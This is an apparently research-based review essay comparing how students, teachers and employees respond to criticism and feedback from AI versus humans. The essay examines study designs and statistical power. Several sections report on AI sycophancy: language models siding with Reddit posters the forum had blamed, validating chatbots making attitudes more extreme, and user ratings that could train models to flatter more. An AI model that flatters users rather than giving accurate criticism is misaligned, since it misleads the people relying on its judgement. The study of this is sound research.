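Students, like doctors, often have their own work to defend when an AI criticizes it. Researchers judge feedback by how students rate it, whether they revise their work, whether the revision is better, and whether they learn something they can use later. These outcomes can differ, since a student may resent a comment and still act on it, or rewrite half an essay without improving it.

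Students often rate feedback from teachers above feedback from AI. *Students' psychological biases towards teacher and AI-generated feedback* (Yu, 2026) cites two recent experiments in which an AI label made feedback seem less trustworthy. Before chatbots were common, Lipnevich and Smith found that students rated identical feedback as more accurate and helpful when they thought it came from a teacher rather than a computer.

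### More changes under the AI label

In Yu's own experiment, 52 international students at a Chinese university, all advanced learners of Chinese, read a short essay about smoking. They also read feedback that the chatbot Kimi had written on it, including five suggestions for revision. One group believed that the feedback came from an AI system and the other that it came from an experienced teacher. The students rated the feedback and then had 45 minutes to revise the essay.

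Students rated the feedback slightly higher on most measures when they thought a teacher had written it, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The largest difference was in accuracy, which students rated 4.17 out of 5 with the teacher label and 3.84 with the AI label. With so few participants, the margin of error on each comparison is about half a standard deviation, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate preference for teachers.

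The AI-labelled group nevertheless made more changes to the essay. The table shows the average number per student.

| Type of change | AI label | Teacher label |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing text | 11.0 | 7.6 |
| Adding text | 8.9 | 7.1 |
| Deleting text | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| Reordering text | 0.7 | 0.8 |

Only the difference in replacements was statistically significant (p = 0.017), and it would not remain significant after a strict correction for testing four types of change. The number of replacements also varied much more among students in the AI-labelled group, so a few students who made many replacements may account for much of the difference.

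Yu counted the changes but did not measure whether they improved the essay, and it is unclear how many of the changes followed the feedback. Yu suggests that students felt freer to go beyond an AI's comments, because making extra changes after a teacher's feedback might imply that the teacher had missed something. Some may also have wanted to show that they could do better than the machine. If so, the extra changes partly reflect students' unwillingness to treat the AI's judgement as final, rather than acceptance of its corrections. Counting how many of the five suggestions each student carried out would help to distinguish the two.

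The essay was also written by a stranger, so nobody had to accept criticism of their own writing. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people will work with AI feedback than that they will accept unwelcome corrections from AI.

Earlier studies that Yu cites found that, in ordinary use, students adopted only about half of the suggestions from automated writing tools. Students who ignored half of the advice from Pigai, a Chinese tool, may have been choosing sensibly, because one of those studies found that it gave correct suggestions in only 59% of grammar cases and 22% of cases involving word combinations.

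### Does the work get better?

Liu and Shi (2026), in *As effective as the teacher, but less motivating*, measured how well students revised their own essays. The 287 undergraduates each wrote about 400 words on whether universities should require a course in AI. A week later, some received feedback from the language model Qwen2.5, some received it from an instructor, and a control group was only asked to review their essays. The AI and the instructor used the same marking criteria and wrote about 300 words each. Students knew whether their feedback came from the AI or the instructor.

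Two raters then scored the revised essays out of 100 without knowing which group they came from. The average score, adjusted for students' first drafts, previous grades and gender, was 54.7 with AI feedback, 54.6 with the instructor's feedback and 48.3 with neither. Students rated both kinds of feedback about equally useful, but the instructor's left them more motivated (5.16 out of 7, compared with 4.90 for the AI's), perhaps because it gave them a stronger sense that someone cared about their writing.

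Liu and Shi describe the two kinds of feedback as statistically equivalent, but they had chosen to treat any difference below 3.7 points as too small to matter. The instructor's feedback improved essays by only 6.3 points relative to the control group, so AI feedback could have lost more than half of that benefit and still counted as equivalent. Their 90% confidence interval runs from the AI's feedback being 2.4 points worse to 2.7 points better. AI feedback could therefore be up to 39% less effective than the instructor's, which is close to the discount in the experiment on COVID-19 conspiracies. The wording of the feedback also differed, so better comments from the AI could have hidden some resistance to feedback labeled as AI.

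The revised essays scored lower than the first drafts, by about 7 points in both feedback groups and 13 in the control group. Liu and Shi point out that students revised at the end of a long session, had slightly less time than for the first draft, and earned course credit for attending regardless of how well they wrote. Feedback from either source limited the decline, but this is weaker evidence than an improvement would have been.

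In a smaller experiment in a real course at the University of Zurich, teachers' feedback improved some aspects of students' work more than AI feedback did. Weidlich, Gotsch and colleagues (2025), in *Teacher, peer, or AI?*, gave 90 students comments on a graded assignment from a teacher, a fellow student or a version of GPT-4 with access to the course materials, without telling them which. Students rated the AI's feedback as fairer than the teacher's, at 8.5 out of 10 compared with 6.7. But after accounting for the quality of the original work, argumentation in the revised assignments averaged 3.0 out of 4 with the teacher's feedback and 2.6 with the AI's. The teacher's feedback also led to better referencing and presentation, while the quality of the content did not differ significantly.

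Students never saw an AI label, so they could not have been reacting to one. The AI's comments appear to have been less useful, even though students found them fairer. Weidlich and colleagues suggest that students may see AI feedback as less judgemental than a teacher's, and note that language models can be supportive to the point of sycophancy. They did not test whether a gentler tone explained the results. If it did, making AI criticism easier to accept could also make it less effective.

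The two experiments may disagree partly because the teachers put in different amounts of effort. The Zurich teachers had about 30 minutes for each assignment, while Liu and Shi's instructor spent about 15. The Zurich students were also working for a grade, so they had more reason to make difficult changes. *Assessing student perceptions and use of instructor versus AI-generated feedback* (2024) also found that instructors' feedback raised scores on a programming task more than AI feedback did.

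A larger set of studies shows no clear difference between AI and human feedback. Kaliisa, Misiejuk and colleagues (2025), in *How does artificial intelligence compare to human feedback?*, combined 41 studies with 4,813 students. Students performed 0.25 standard deviations better with AI feedback (confidence interval: 0.11 worse to 0.60 better) and rated human feedback 0.20 standard deviations higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. Results varied so widely across studies that these averages are a poor guide to any particular classroom. The averages also measure the total effect of AI feedback, not the separate effect of labeling it as AI.

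### Correcting misconceptions in maths lessons

A student's essay may improve only because the student copied the suggested changes. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM team and the online maths platform Eedi, tested whether pupils could apply what they had learned to new problems. The 165 pupils, aged 13 to 15, came from five British secondary schools. Whenever a pupil got the first question in a unit wrong, they received help before trying again. Some pupils always got a written hint about the misconception behind their answer. The others chatted with a tutor, randomly assigned in each session to be either a human or LearnLM, a language model Google had adapted for teaching.

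| Outcome after the mistake | Written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with human supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered the same question correctly on the next try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Answered at least one question in the unit correctly | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| Answered the first question of the next unit correctly | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

Pupils corrected their mistakes about equally often with LearnLM and with human tutors, and far more often with either than with a hint. The last row is the best test of learning because pupils worked on a new topic without help. Those tutored by LearnLM did 5.5 percentage points better than those tutored by humans, with a plausible range from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better. The researchers estimated a 93.6% probability that LearnLM was better.

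The trial shows that AI can help pupils give up misconceptions, but not that pupils accept correction from something they know to be an AI. Pupils knew that tutors might use AI, but the screen looked the same whether or not LearnLM was writing the messages. Qualified teachers also checked every message before pupils saw it, and approved about three-quarters without changes. They intervened most often to change the pace of the conversation, because LearnLM's repeated questions could exasperate pupils. One teacher described pupils who had found the answer and wanted to leave while LearnLM was still asking them to explain it. Without supervision, more pupils might have stopped listening, for reasons unrelated to disliking correction.

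Students may also fail to act on criticism from a teacher or an AI because they don't understand it, rather than because they reject it. In *From automated scoring to learning diagnosis*, one class received teacher-reviewed AI diagnoses of problems in their English writing. Their writing scores rose by 5.92 points, compared with 3.58 in a control class. The quality of students' revisions was most strongly associated with how well they understood the feedback.

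### Do people remember criticism better when it comes from AI?

None of these classroom studies separates welcome from unwelcome feedback. Turel (2025), in *To learn or not learn from AI?*, did so in four preregistered experiments with 1,766 people. Participants received feedback containing insights that were new to them and later took a memory test. Turel varied the source of the feedback (AI or human), whether it was positive or negative, and the instructions for the test.

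People remembered new insights better after negative feedback from an AI than from a human. The source made no difference for positive feedback. If people especially resisted unwelcome messages from machines, they should have remembered the insights less well after negative feedback from the AI.

Turel found no difference for positive feedback, but there could still be a small one. The experiments averaged about 440 participants each. If Turel divided participants evenly among the four combinations of source and feedback, each group had about 110 people, and a single experiment could easily miss a difference of less than a quarter of a standard deviation. Finding a significant effect only for negative feedback also doesn't establish that the source mattered more for negative feedback than for positive.

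Criticism from an AI can evidently hurt people's pride, even if they remember more of it than they would from a human. Turel found that people who received negative feedback from AI still showed *mnemic neglect*, the tendency to remember threatening information about oneself less well. Anger and a drop in self-esteem helped explain the effects.

Someone can also remember an AI's criticism and still think it is wrong, or remember it because it seemed unfair. The experiments are good evidence that people don't ignore negative feedback merely because it comes from AI, but weaker evidence that they believe it.

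People can avoid some criticism by not asking for it. *Effects of AI Feedback on Learning, the Skill Gap, and Intellectual Diversity* found that people were far more likely to seek AI feedback after a success than after a failure, although feedback on failures improved their later performance and feedback on successes made it worse. More skilled people were much more willing than others to ask for feedback after a failure. The study did not compare AI feedback with human feedback, and people may be just as reluctant to ask a teacher what they did wrong.

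### When the AI's grade is too harsh

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested how well teachers decide whether to accept an AI's criticism of students, in a preregistered experiment with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's answers to an exercise in the teacher's subject, with a grade of 5 out of 10 that supposedly came from either a colleague or an algorithm. A checklist showed which of the five parts of the work were correct. The teachers then gave their own grade.

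The grade of 5 was always wrong. For some teachers, the checklist showed four correct parts, so the student deserved 8 and 5 was too harsh. For others, it showed only one correct part, so the student deserved 2 and 5 was too generous. The table shows how far, on average, the teachers' own grades were from the fair grade.

| Suggested grade | Distance from the fair grade, human label | Distance from the fair grade, AI label |
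|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Too generous (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 |

Teachers corrected overly harsh grades less when they thought an algorithm had given them. The AI label increased the distance from the fair grade by 0.30 points, or 22% (confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50), after adjustment for differences between the teachers.

For generous grades, the label had no significant effect. The estimate was a reduction of 0.11 points, with a confidence interval from a reduction of 0.63 to an increase of 0.41. That interval includes an effect as large as the one for harsh grades, but Goulas and colleagues also tested the two situations together and found that the label's effect differed significantly between them.

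The teachers were judging grades given to students' work, not their own, and an unfair grade would hurt only the student. The experiment therefore shows that a third party can find a negative verdict harder to overrule when it seems to come from an AI. It does not show that students accept harsh grades more readily from an AI, or that teachers would accept an AI's criticism of their own lessons.

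The teachers deferred to AI even though their average willingness to let it grade students was −1.03 on a scale from −5 to 5, and they rated its use for grading as somewhat unethical (−1.33). Rigissa Megalokonomou, one of the researchers, says in Dolan (2026), *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, that "distrust didn't make them more vigilant". As in the investment games, stated distrust of AI was a poor predictor of behaviour.

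Goulas and colleagues suggest that harshness made the algorithm seem competent and accountable, which discouraged teachers from overruling it. The evidence for this explanation is less clear than the evidence for the effect. Teachers rated the algorithm as less able than a human colleague whether or not the grade was harsh, although the gap was smaller when it was. They also gave these ratings after choosing their own grade, so some may have adjusted their opinion of the grader to fit that choice.

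The effect was significant among teachers under 51, those with postgraduate degrees and those who were confident with technology, but not among older, less educated or less confident teachers. The differences between these groups are uncertain, so it is too early to conclude that younger or more confident teachers are worse at checking AI. But there is little reason to assume that teachers' familiarity with technology will protect students from unfair AI grades.

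The checklist also made the errors unusually easy to spot. In ordinary marking, teachers have to decide which answers deserve credit, often under time pressure. That could make them rely more on the AI's grade, or make them form their own opinion before looking at it. A school that lets students appeal against AI grades could reduce the risk of teachers relying on the AI by having them mark the work before seeing its grade.

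## What happens when AI tells people they are wrong in a personal dispute?

Someone who has fallen out with a friend usually can't look up the right answer, as a teacher marking an exercise can. They may also want to reject criticism more than a teacher wants to defend a grade, because it concerns how they have treated other people. Gadget's *What happens when AI disagrees with you?* (2026) describes research by Atakan Atamer and colleagues at the University of Michigan on how people respond when an AI disagrees with them about such matters.

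Each of the 482 American participants considered one of three hypothetical dilemmas, none with an objectively right answer. The dilemmas were about a conflict between a partner and family, whether to forgive a partner who had cheated, and whether to tell a group of friends that you want something different from them. Participants made a choice and rated how strongly they believed in it. They then read a reply from an AI that either agreed with their reasoning or challenged it, and the researchers measured their confidence in the choice.

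Agreement made people more confident, but a challenge did not significantly reduce their confidence. People who read a challenge were more likely to see AI as machine-like and bad at understanding emotions, and were less interested in using it for similar conversations. Atamer suggests that people "may simply discount the AI's response" instead of reconsidering.

However, every reply came from an AI, so the study can't show whether people would have listened more to a person. People also seem to give agreement more weight than disagreement when the feedback comes from other people. *The aversive signature of social disagreement* describes this as a general tendency, and its experiments attributed the feedback to a previous participant.

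The lack of a fall in confidence is also weaker evidence than it seems. If half the participants read a challenge, a fall of less than about 0.13 standard deviations would not have been statistically significant, so the study could have missed a small fall, though a large one is unlikely. People may also become surer of a choice just by thinking about it and rating it again. As an invented example, if the second rating were 3 points higher with no reply, 6 points higher after agreement and unchanged after a challenge, the challenge would have lowered confidence by 3 points compared with no reply, as much as agreement raised it.

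Keeping the same view may also have been reasonable. Someone who has decided to forgive a partner may already have considered every argument the AI makes for leaving. The AI was arguing against one of several defensible choices, not correcting a mistake.

People may also listen to an AI they see as machine-like. Georgia Tech's *AI Shouldn’t Try to Be Your Friend* describes experiments in which people who found an AI agent more human-like changed their answers less to match its own. One experiment used moral questions, such as what to do when a restaurant has undercharged you. Participants preferred a human-like voice agent but listened more to a robotic one.

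### The same criticism from an AI or a person

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing whether people discount an AI's criticism of their behaviour, in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first measured how often AI criticises people, using 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had blamed the poster in every case, but 11 language models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average. These models were tested in 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

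For their label experiment, Cheng and colleagues chose four posts for which the forum had blamed the poster but GPT-4o had not. The disputes concerned extended family, shared housing, caring for children and social expectations. Each of the 801 participants imagined being the poster in one dispute and read a reply that either affirmed or criticised what they had done. Some believed an AI had written the reply, and others believed a person had.

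An AI had in fact written all the replies. According to an earlier version of the article (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o produced the affirming replies unprompted, then rewrote them as criticism in the same style, using the arguments of the forum members who had blamed the poster.

Participants wrote a message to the other person in the dispute, then rated how far they had been in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. The table shows the effect on ratings of affirming participants instead of criticising them, and of labelling the reply as human instead of AI. The trust scales ran from 0 to 7 and the others from 1 to 7.

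| Rating | Affirming instead of critical | Human label instead of AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +1.55 | No significant effect |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.04 | No significant effect |
| Quality of the reply | +0.90 | +0.64 |
| Likelihood of asking the same source again | +0.96 | +0.67 |
| Trust in the source's competence | +0.68 | +0.56 |
| Trust in the source's morals | +0.68 | +1.09 |

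People thought less of the reply and its author when they believed it came from an AI. But the AI label did not significantly change how strongly they felt they were in the right or how willing they were to make amends. It also did not significantly change the gap between affirming and critical replies on either measure. Cheng and colleagues, who were mainly worried about flattery, conclude that knowing a reply comes from an AI doesn't protect people from being flattered into a view. By the same reasoning, there is no sign that the label weakened the effect of criticism.

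Unlike the Michigan study, this experiment randomly varied both the reply's apparent source and whether it was welcome. Participants read identical text under both source labels. In an exploratory analysis, 75% of people who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault in their message to the other person, compared with 50% of those who had received affirmation.

### What a missing comparison group hides

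With about 200 people in each of its four groups, the experiment would probably have detected a general discount on AI advice as large as the 43% found in the experiment on COVID-19 conspiracies, but it could have missed one of 20% or 30%. If the AI label had reduced the influence of both kinds of reply by 43%, the 1.5-point gap between them would have shrunk by almost 0.7 points. The margin of error on such a change was about 0.5 points, assuming that individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.7, which roughly fits the published confidence intervals.

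The study is a much weaker test of whether people discount *criticism* from an AI, because nobody rated the dispute without reading a reply. Participants rated how right they were at about 3.6 after criticism and 5.1 after affirmation. Criticism may have lowered their rating by 1.5 points, with affirmation having no effect. But they may also have given themselves 3.6 without any reply, in which case only affirmation had an effect and an AI label could not have made criticism less influential.

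Among people who read criticism, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of a third of a point between the labels. That would be a discount of about a fifth if criticism lowered ratings by 1.5 points, but two-thirds if it lowered them by only half a point.

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral baseline. A neutral reply might not have provided one, since they found that people often took neutral replies as implicit approval. A group that rated the dispute without any reply would avoid this problem.

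The replies also had a neutral, machine-like style, so some participants may have doubted that a person wrote them, which would have made the label look less important than it was. However, participants trusted the supposed human much more than the AI, so many must have believed the label or at least paid attention to it. The style itself probably mattered little. In a separate experiment with 804 people, Cheng and colleagues labelled every reply as AI and gave half of them the tone of a close friend. The friendlier tone did not significantly change how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends.

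An older result seems to conflict with these findings. In *The Moral Turing Test* (2024), 230 people read moral judgments by humans and language models, guessed which were which, and rated how much they agreed with each one. They generally preferred the language models' judgments but agreed less with those they thought came from a machine. Since participants guessed the source themselves, they may have disagreed with a judgment first and then attributed it to a machine because it seemed odd or cold. Cheng and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning the labels at random.

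### Does disagreement change minds at all?

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, by Steve Rathje and colleagues, reports three experiments in which 3,285 people discussed political issues rather than personal disputes. The experiments included a comparison group that heard neither agreement nor disagreement. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o, according to Hedrih (2026) in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*.

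The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four versions. One validated their views on gun control, another questioned those views, and a third discussed gun control without special instructions. The fourth, the control, talked about owning dogs and cats. Participants rated their support for gun control and their certainty about it before and after the conversation.

*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that, compared with the control group, the disagreeable chatbot made people's attitudes 2.28 points less extreme, while the validating chatbot made them 2.68 points more extreme and 4.04 points more certain. Rathje and colleagues found that disagreement also lowered certainty. These shifts are small, but disagreement changed attitudes almost as much as agreement did, so people did not simply dismiss it.

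People viewed the disagreeable chatbots as highly biased and the validating ones as unbiased, although the researchers had instructed the validating ones to take the user's side. This looks like source derogation, but people's views still shifted somewhat, and they might have shifted further if people had trusted the chatbot more. People might have accused a human adviser of bias just as readily, but the experiments didn't include one.

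These results also suggest that Cheng and colleagues' label experiment could have missed a large discount on AI criticism. If criticism and affirmation contributed to the 1.5-point gap in how much people felt they were in the right in the same proportions as disagreement and agreement did here, criticism lowered ratings by about 0.7 points. A discount of almost half would then be a difference of a third of a point between the labels, which the experiment could easily have missed. The comparison is rough because political attitudes differ from judgments about one's own behaviour. But it shows that Cheng and colleagues' result is compatible with anything from no discount on AI criticism to one as large as in the COVID-19 experiment.

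The second experiment by Rathje and colleagues extended the method to abortion, immigration and universal healthcare, with GPT-5 as the chatbot and 1,019 participants. The third, with 1,183 people and models from three companies, tested the effects of facts and validation separately. When the chatbots supplied facts, validating ones left people with more extreme attitudes than disagreeable ones did, but without facts there was no difference.

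Facts may therefore help explain why disagreement changed attitudes in these experiments but had no significant effect in Atamer's. An AI can cite statistics about gun deaths, but few facts can settle whether someone should forgive a partner. A lack of facts can't be the whole explanation, because agreement still raised confidence in Atamer's dilemmas.

People may also be quicker to suspect bias in politics, where an AI that disagrees with them appears to support the other side. In the personal disputes, participants in Cheng and colleagues' study described the AI as objective or fair about as often when it criticised them as when it affirmed them. This is some evidence that people can accept an AI as a fair judge of their behaviour even when its verdict is unwelcome.

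But the effect of criticism may depend on whether people see the adviser as objective. In the label experiment, the gap between affirming and critical replies was larger among people who saw their adviser as more objective. Perhaps those who considered it biased felt free to ignore it. Participants rated the adviser's objectivity after reading the reply, though, so some may have called it objective because it had already convinced them.

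### When the dispute is their own

It is easier to admit fault in a stranger's conflict than in your own, so Cheng and colleagues ran another experiment using people's own conflicts. The 800 participants had each had a conflict similar to one of four examples, such as excluding someone or getting involved in someone else's business. Each participant discussed their conflict with GPT-4o over eight rounds of messages. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the participant's actions as either reasonable and justified or unreasonable and unjustified.

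After talking to the affirming AI, people felt 1.03 points more in the right than after talking to the critical one (confidence interval 0.81 to 1.26). They were also 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship. The table compares how strongly people felt they were in the right across the three experiments. The averages after criticism are approximate because they come from dividing each gap by the reported percentage increase.

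| Experiment | Average after criticism (1–7) | Gap between affirmation and criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, varied tone | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| Imagined dispute, AI or human label | 3.6 | 1.5 |
| Own dispute, live conversation with AI | 4.2 | 1.0 |

After eight rounds of criticism, people discussing their own conflict still rated themselves slightly more right than wrong, whereas people imagining someone else's conflict conceded that they were more wrong than right. Motivated reasoning would predict this difference.

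But the disputes also differed. Cheng and colleagues chose imagined disputes in which the Reddit forum had blamed the poster, but asked for real conflicts that were ambiguous and had fairly low stakes. People also knew much more about their own conflict than the AI did and could argue with its account.

Some resistance to the critical AI was probably justified. It was told to condemn the participant's actions whatever had happened, so it must have criticised some people who had behaved well. Discounting its criticism would be harmful only where the criticism was accurate, and nobody independently judged who was at fault in the real conflicts.

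The conversations also don't show whether a human critic would have done better, since everybody knew they were talking to an AI. Someone who rejects an AI's criticism might also reject a friend's. The missing experiment would have people discuss their own conflict with a critic randomly labeled as an AI or a human. If criticism lowers people's feeling of being in the right by half a point, the experiment would need about 870 people per label for an 80% chance of detecting a 43% discount on criticism labeled as AI.

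### People prefer the AI that takes their side

People who change their minds after criticism from an AI may still choose a more agreeable one next time. In the live conversations, participants rated the affirming AI's responses about 9% higher in quality than the critical AI's and were about 13% more willing to use it again for similar questions. They also trusted the affirming AI's competence and morals more. These differences are not large, and the critical AI still scored roughly 5 out of 7 for quality and 4.7 for willingness to use it again, so most people did not reject it outright.

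In the label experiment, affirmation raised willingness to return by 0.96 points, while a human label raised it by 0.67. If the two effects add together, people would be at least as willing to return to an AI that took their side as to a person who criticised them. The difference of 0.29 points is too uncertain to show that they would prefer the AI.

Rathje and colleagues found the same preference in people's ratings, and participants also consistently chose to interact with validating chatbots over disagreeable ones. Validation made the conversations more enjoyable, while a one-sided selection of facts made participants' attitudes more extreme.

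This preference can make a correcting AI less effective over time, even if people take each correction seriously. Someone who switches to a more agreeable chatbot after one unwelcome reply won't get the next correction. An experiment with a single conversation can't detect this because the researchers choose which AI each participant talks to.

Users' higher ratings for flattery also give developers a reason to keep their models agreeable. Cheng and colleagues point out that companies train models partly on what satisfies users immediately, so a model could learn from these ratings to flatter more. They suggest that telling users about sycophancy might make them trust it less.

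However, AI may not flatter by default on every subject. In the political conversations, GPT-4o without special instructions did not make people's attitudes significantly more extreme, as Iyer notes, although Rathje and colleagues had expected it to. The same model had defended the posters in all four disputes that Cheng and colleagues used, but they had picked those disputes for that reason.

None of these experiments followed people long enough to see whether they abandoned a chatbot that criticised them. Someone who is annoyed by an AI's criticism and says they would rather not use it again may still return because it is useful for other things. People may also avoid friends who criticise them, so even if many people stopped using critical chatbots, that alone would not show that they tolerate less criticism from AI than from humans.

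## Is a negative verdict at work easier to accept from AI?

An employee can't walk away from a bad performance review as easily as a chatbot user can close the window on unwelcome criticism. Companies already use AI to give employees feedback on their work. At the insurer MetLife, for example, AI follows employees' conversations with customers and recommends improvements (Tong, Jia and colleagues, 2021, *The Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback*). Some experiments suggest that employees take negative feedback better from AI than from a manager, and others suggest the opposite.

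The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. An employee who is denied a bonus might decide not to appeal because she thinks the decision was right, or because she sees no point in arguing with a computer. If she thinks it was right, she might work harder or become discouraged. Labeling a verdict as AI-generated could therefore make people less likely to challenge it without making them more likely to believe it or improve their work.

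### Fairness and acceptance

The main evidence in AI's favour comes from research at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. *For Me or Against Me?* (Choi and Chao, 2024) reports six experiments with 2,794 people. In five, participants imagined a dispute or an accident at work, followed by a decision from a human resources manager or an AI system.

In the first experiment, 177 students imagined being an intern in a dispute over who deserved the credit for a project and a job offer. When they lost, they rated the AI as fairer than the manager by 0.72 points on a seven-point scale (confidence interval 0.22 to 1.22). In the second, 421 American adults imagined a similar dispute over a bonus. When they lost, they rated the AI as fairer by 0.53 points (0.13 to 0.93). When participants won, their ratings of the AI and the manager did not differ significantly in either experiment.

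Losing the bonus lowered the manager's fairness rating by 2.35 points and the AI's by 1.51, a statistically significant difference. If people especially resisted bad news from machines, we would expect the AI's rating to have fallen more.

In two more experiments, the second preregistered, a total of 886 people imagined causing a car accident while speeding to cover a colleague's shift. When the company fired them, participants found the decision more acceptable from AI than from a human because it seemed fairer. AI had no such advantage when the company let them off or suspended them for three months. A three-month suspension is also unwelcome, so AI's advantage may be limited to the harshest verdicts.

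The evidence on acceptance is weaker than the evidence on fairness. Choi and Chao estimated how much AI raised acceptance *by seeming fairer*. This indirect effect can be positive even if AI doesn't raise acceptance overall, because people may dislike an AI's decision for other reasons. Participants only rated how acceptable the decision was, and had no real decision to appeal. In a 2026 article for managers, Chao and Choi write that people are "far less inclined to question or appeal" a negative decision by AI, which is a stronger claim than these ratings can support.

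Choi and Chao worry that employees will accept unfair decisions too readily, much as the Greek teachers corrected an overly harsh grade less when they thought an algorithm had given it. They suggest teaching employees about AI bias. In their last experiment, 1,092 people imagined not getting a bonus, and some of those with an AI decision-maker first read that AI can learn the biases of human managers. Choi and Chao conclude that this warning removed the AI's advantage in perceived fairness.

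The published figures don't establish whether the warning reduced the AI's advantage in perceived fairness. They imply that participants rated the AI 0.29 points fairer than the manager without the warning and 0.16 points fairer with it. This difference of 0.13 points is within the margin of error of about 0.2, so the warning may have halved the advantage or had no effect. The statistical test compared the warned group with the average of all three groups, not with the manager group.

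By contrast, Yalcin and colleagues found in 2022 that bad news only weakened customers' preference for a human decision-maker. Choi and Chao suggest that the results differ because the customers were applying for something new, while the employees risked losing something they already had. This doesn't fit all of Choi and Chao's scenarios, since the interns were competing for a job offer and the bonus was also a potential gain. Another difference is that the employees had lost to a colleague, so they may have suspected a human manager of favouritism.

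Research on fairness outside the workplace is also mixed. *Teacher or Artificial Intelligence?* (2026), a paper on decisions in schools, cites experiments with conflicting results. In one study of undergraduate essays, students became noticeably less confident in their grades after learning that an AI had given them.

### Believing the criticism

People can think an assessor is impartial and still think the assessment is wrong. Wang, Long and colleagues (2024), in *A Human-Machine Comparative Study on Employee Motivation for Performance Improvement*, asked about fairness and accuracy separately in two of their four experiments. The 310 Chinese employees in these two experiments completed work tasks and learned from an AI or a human assessor that they had scored in the bottom 18%. In the second of these experiments, the feedback also included comments on their answers.

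| Rating out of 7 | AI | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness, first experiment | 5.31 | 4.84 |
| Fairness, second experiment | 6.14 | 5.74 |
| Accuracy, first experiment | 3.80 | 3.78 |
| Accuracy, second experiment | 5.48 | 5.33 |

Employees rated the AI's feedback as significantly fairer than the human's but not significantly more accurate, so they seem to have believed the AI about as much as the human. The second experiment, which gives the more precise estimate, makes it unlikely that the AI's accuracy rating was more than about 0.15 points below the human's. This is evidence against a large discount, at least in what people say they believe.

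If people believe criticism, it should also lower their confidence. In *The Impact of AI Negative Feedback vs. Leader Negative Feedback*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured *self-efficacy*, a person's belief that they can do a task well. They ran three experiments with 772 full-time employees in China and the United States. In the first two, participants imagined a monthly report that placed them in the bottom 30% of their department. In the third, they suggested ideas for an office coffee area and received the same verdict regardless of how good the ideas were.

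In all three experiments, self-efficacy was lower after criticism from AI than after the same criticism from a leader. The gap was largest in the American experiment, where self-efficacy averaged 2.63 out of 5 after criticism from AI and 3.45 after criticism from a leader. But people felt less ashamed when the criticism came from AI (3.05 compared with 3.47), as one would expect if AI poses less of a threat to their social image.

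Li and colleagues call the effect on self-efficacy the "dark side" of AI feedback, but it may also be a sign that people took criticism more seriously when it came from AI. They had predicted the effect because an AI's verdict seems objective and is therefore harder to dismiss. The experiments don't settle this, because nobody rated how accurate the criticism was. Employees might also lose confidence because a company that uses AI to judge its staff seems likely to replace them with it.

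In the third experiment, Li and colleagues also varied how much people thought they knew about AI by telling them, at random, that they had beaten either 90% or 10% of others on an AI quiz. Among those told 90%, self-efficacy averaged 2.40 after criticism from AI and 3.07 after criticism from a leader. Among those told 10%, the averages were 2.52 and 2.61. People told they had done well seem to have stayed more confident than the others after a leader's criticism, but not after an AI's. Perhaps people who think they know a lot about AI find its judgement harder to dismiss.

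In Li and colleagues' American experiment, people were less inclined to withdraw from work, for example by thinking about being absent, after criticism from AI than from a leader. Li and colleagues also conclude that AI criticism makes employees more likely to withdraw by damaging their self-efficacy, but this was only one of several effects. On a five-point scale, lower self-efficacy raised the intention to withdraw by 0.12 points, while lower shame reduced it by 0.10. AI criticism reduced it by a further 0.34 points for reasons that neither self-efficacy nor shame explained. Together, these effects add up to a reduction of about 0.3 points.

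### Wanting to improve

Wang and colleagues mainly studied whether criticism made people want to do better. In three of their experiments, some employees did objective tasks, such as forecasting sales, and others did subjective ones, such as resolving a conflict between coworkers. After the criticism, they rated their motivation to improve on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Experiment | Objective task, AI | Objective task, human | Subjective task, AI | Subjective task, human |
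|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test for new employees | 5.71 | 4.60 | 5.63 | 6.13 |
| Skills competition | 5.60 | 4.35 | 4.57 | 4.92 |
| Management assessment | 6.19 | 5.09 | 5.95 | 6.43 |

On objective tasks, AI criticism motivated people more than human criticism did, by at least a point in every experiment. On subjective tasks, human criticism was more motivating, although the difference in the skills competition was not statistically significant. In two of the three experiments, the type of task had little effect on the motivation of people criticised by AI but a large effect on that of people criticised by a human. So the pattern may come as much from people resenting a human's judgement of their arithmetic as from special respect for AI.

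Wang and colleagues found evidence that the pattern arises because people are more motivated when they think the result reflects their own effort or ability. On objective tasks, people were more likely to think this when the criticism came from AI, and on subjective tasks, when it came from a human. Fairness doesn't explain the pattern, because AI's advantage in fairness did not depend significantly on the type of task.

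*Source matters, AI anxiety less so* (Marót, Palcsó and Szabó, 2026) found a clear preference for human feedback. The researchers asked 192 employees in Hungary to imagine a performance review from their supervisor. The review praised them for meeting deadlines but told them to pay more attention to discussions and communication. Everyone read the same review, but the researchers varied how the supervisor had supposedly produced it. Participants then gave ratings from 1 to 7.

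| How the supervisor produced the review | Willingness to correct the mistake | Effect on work motivation | Effect on relationship with supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote it personally | 6.02 | 4.79 | 4.69 |
| Wrote it, then refined it with AI | 5.56 | 4.68 | 4.22 |
| Had AI write it, then reviewed it | 5.18 | 4.30 | 3.98 |
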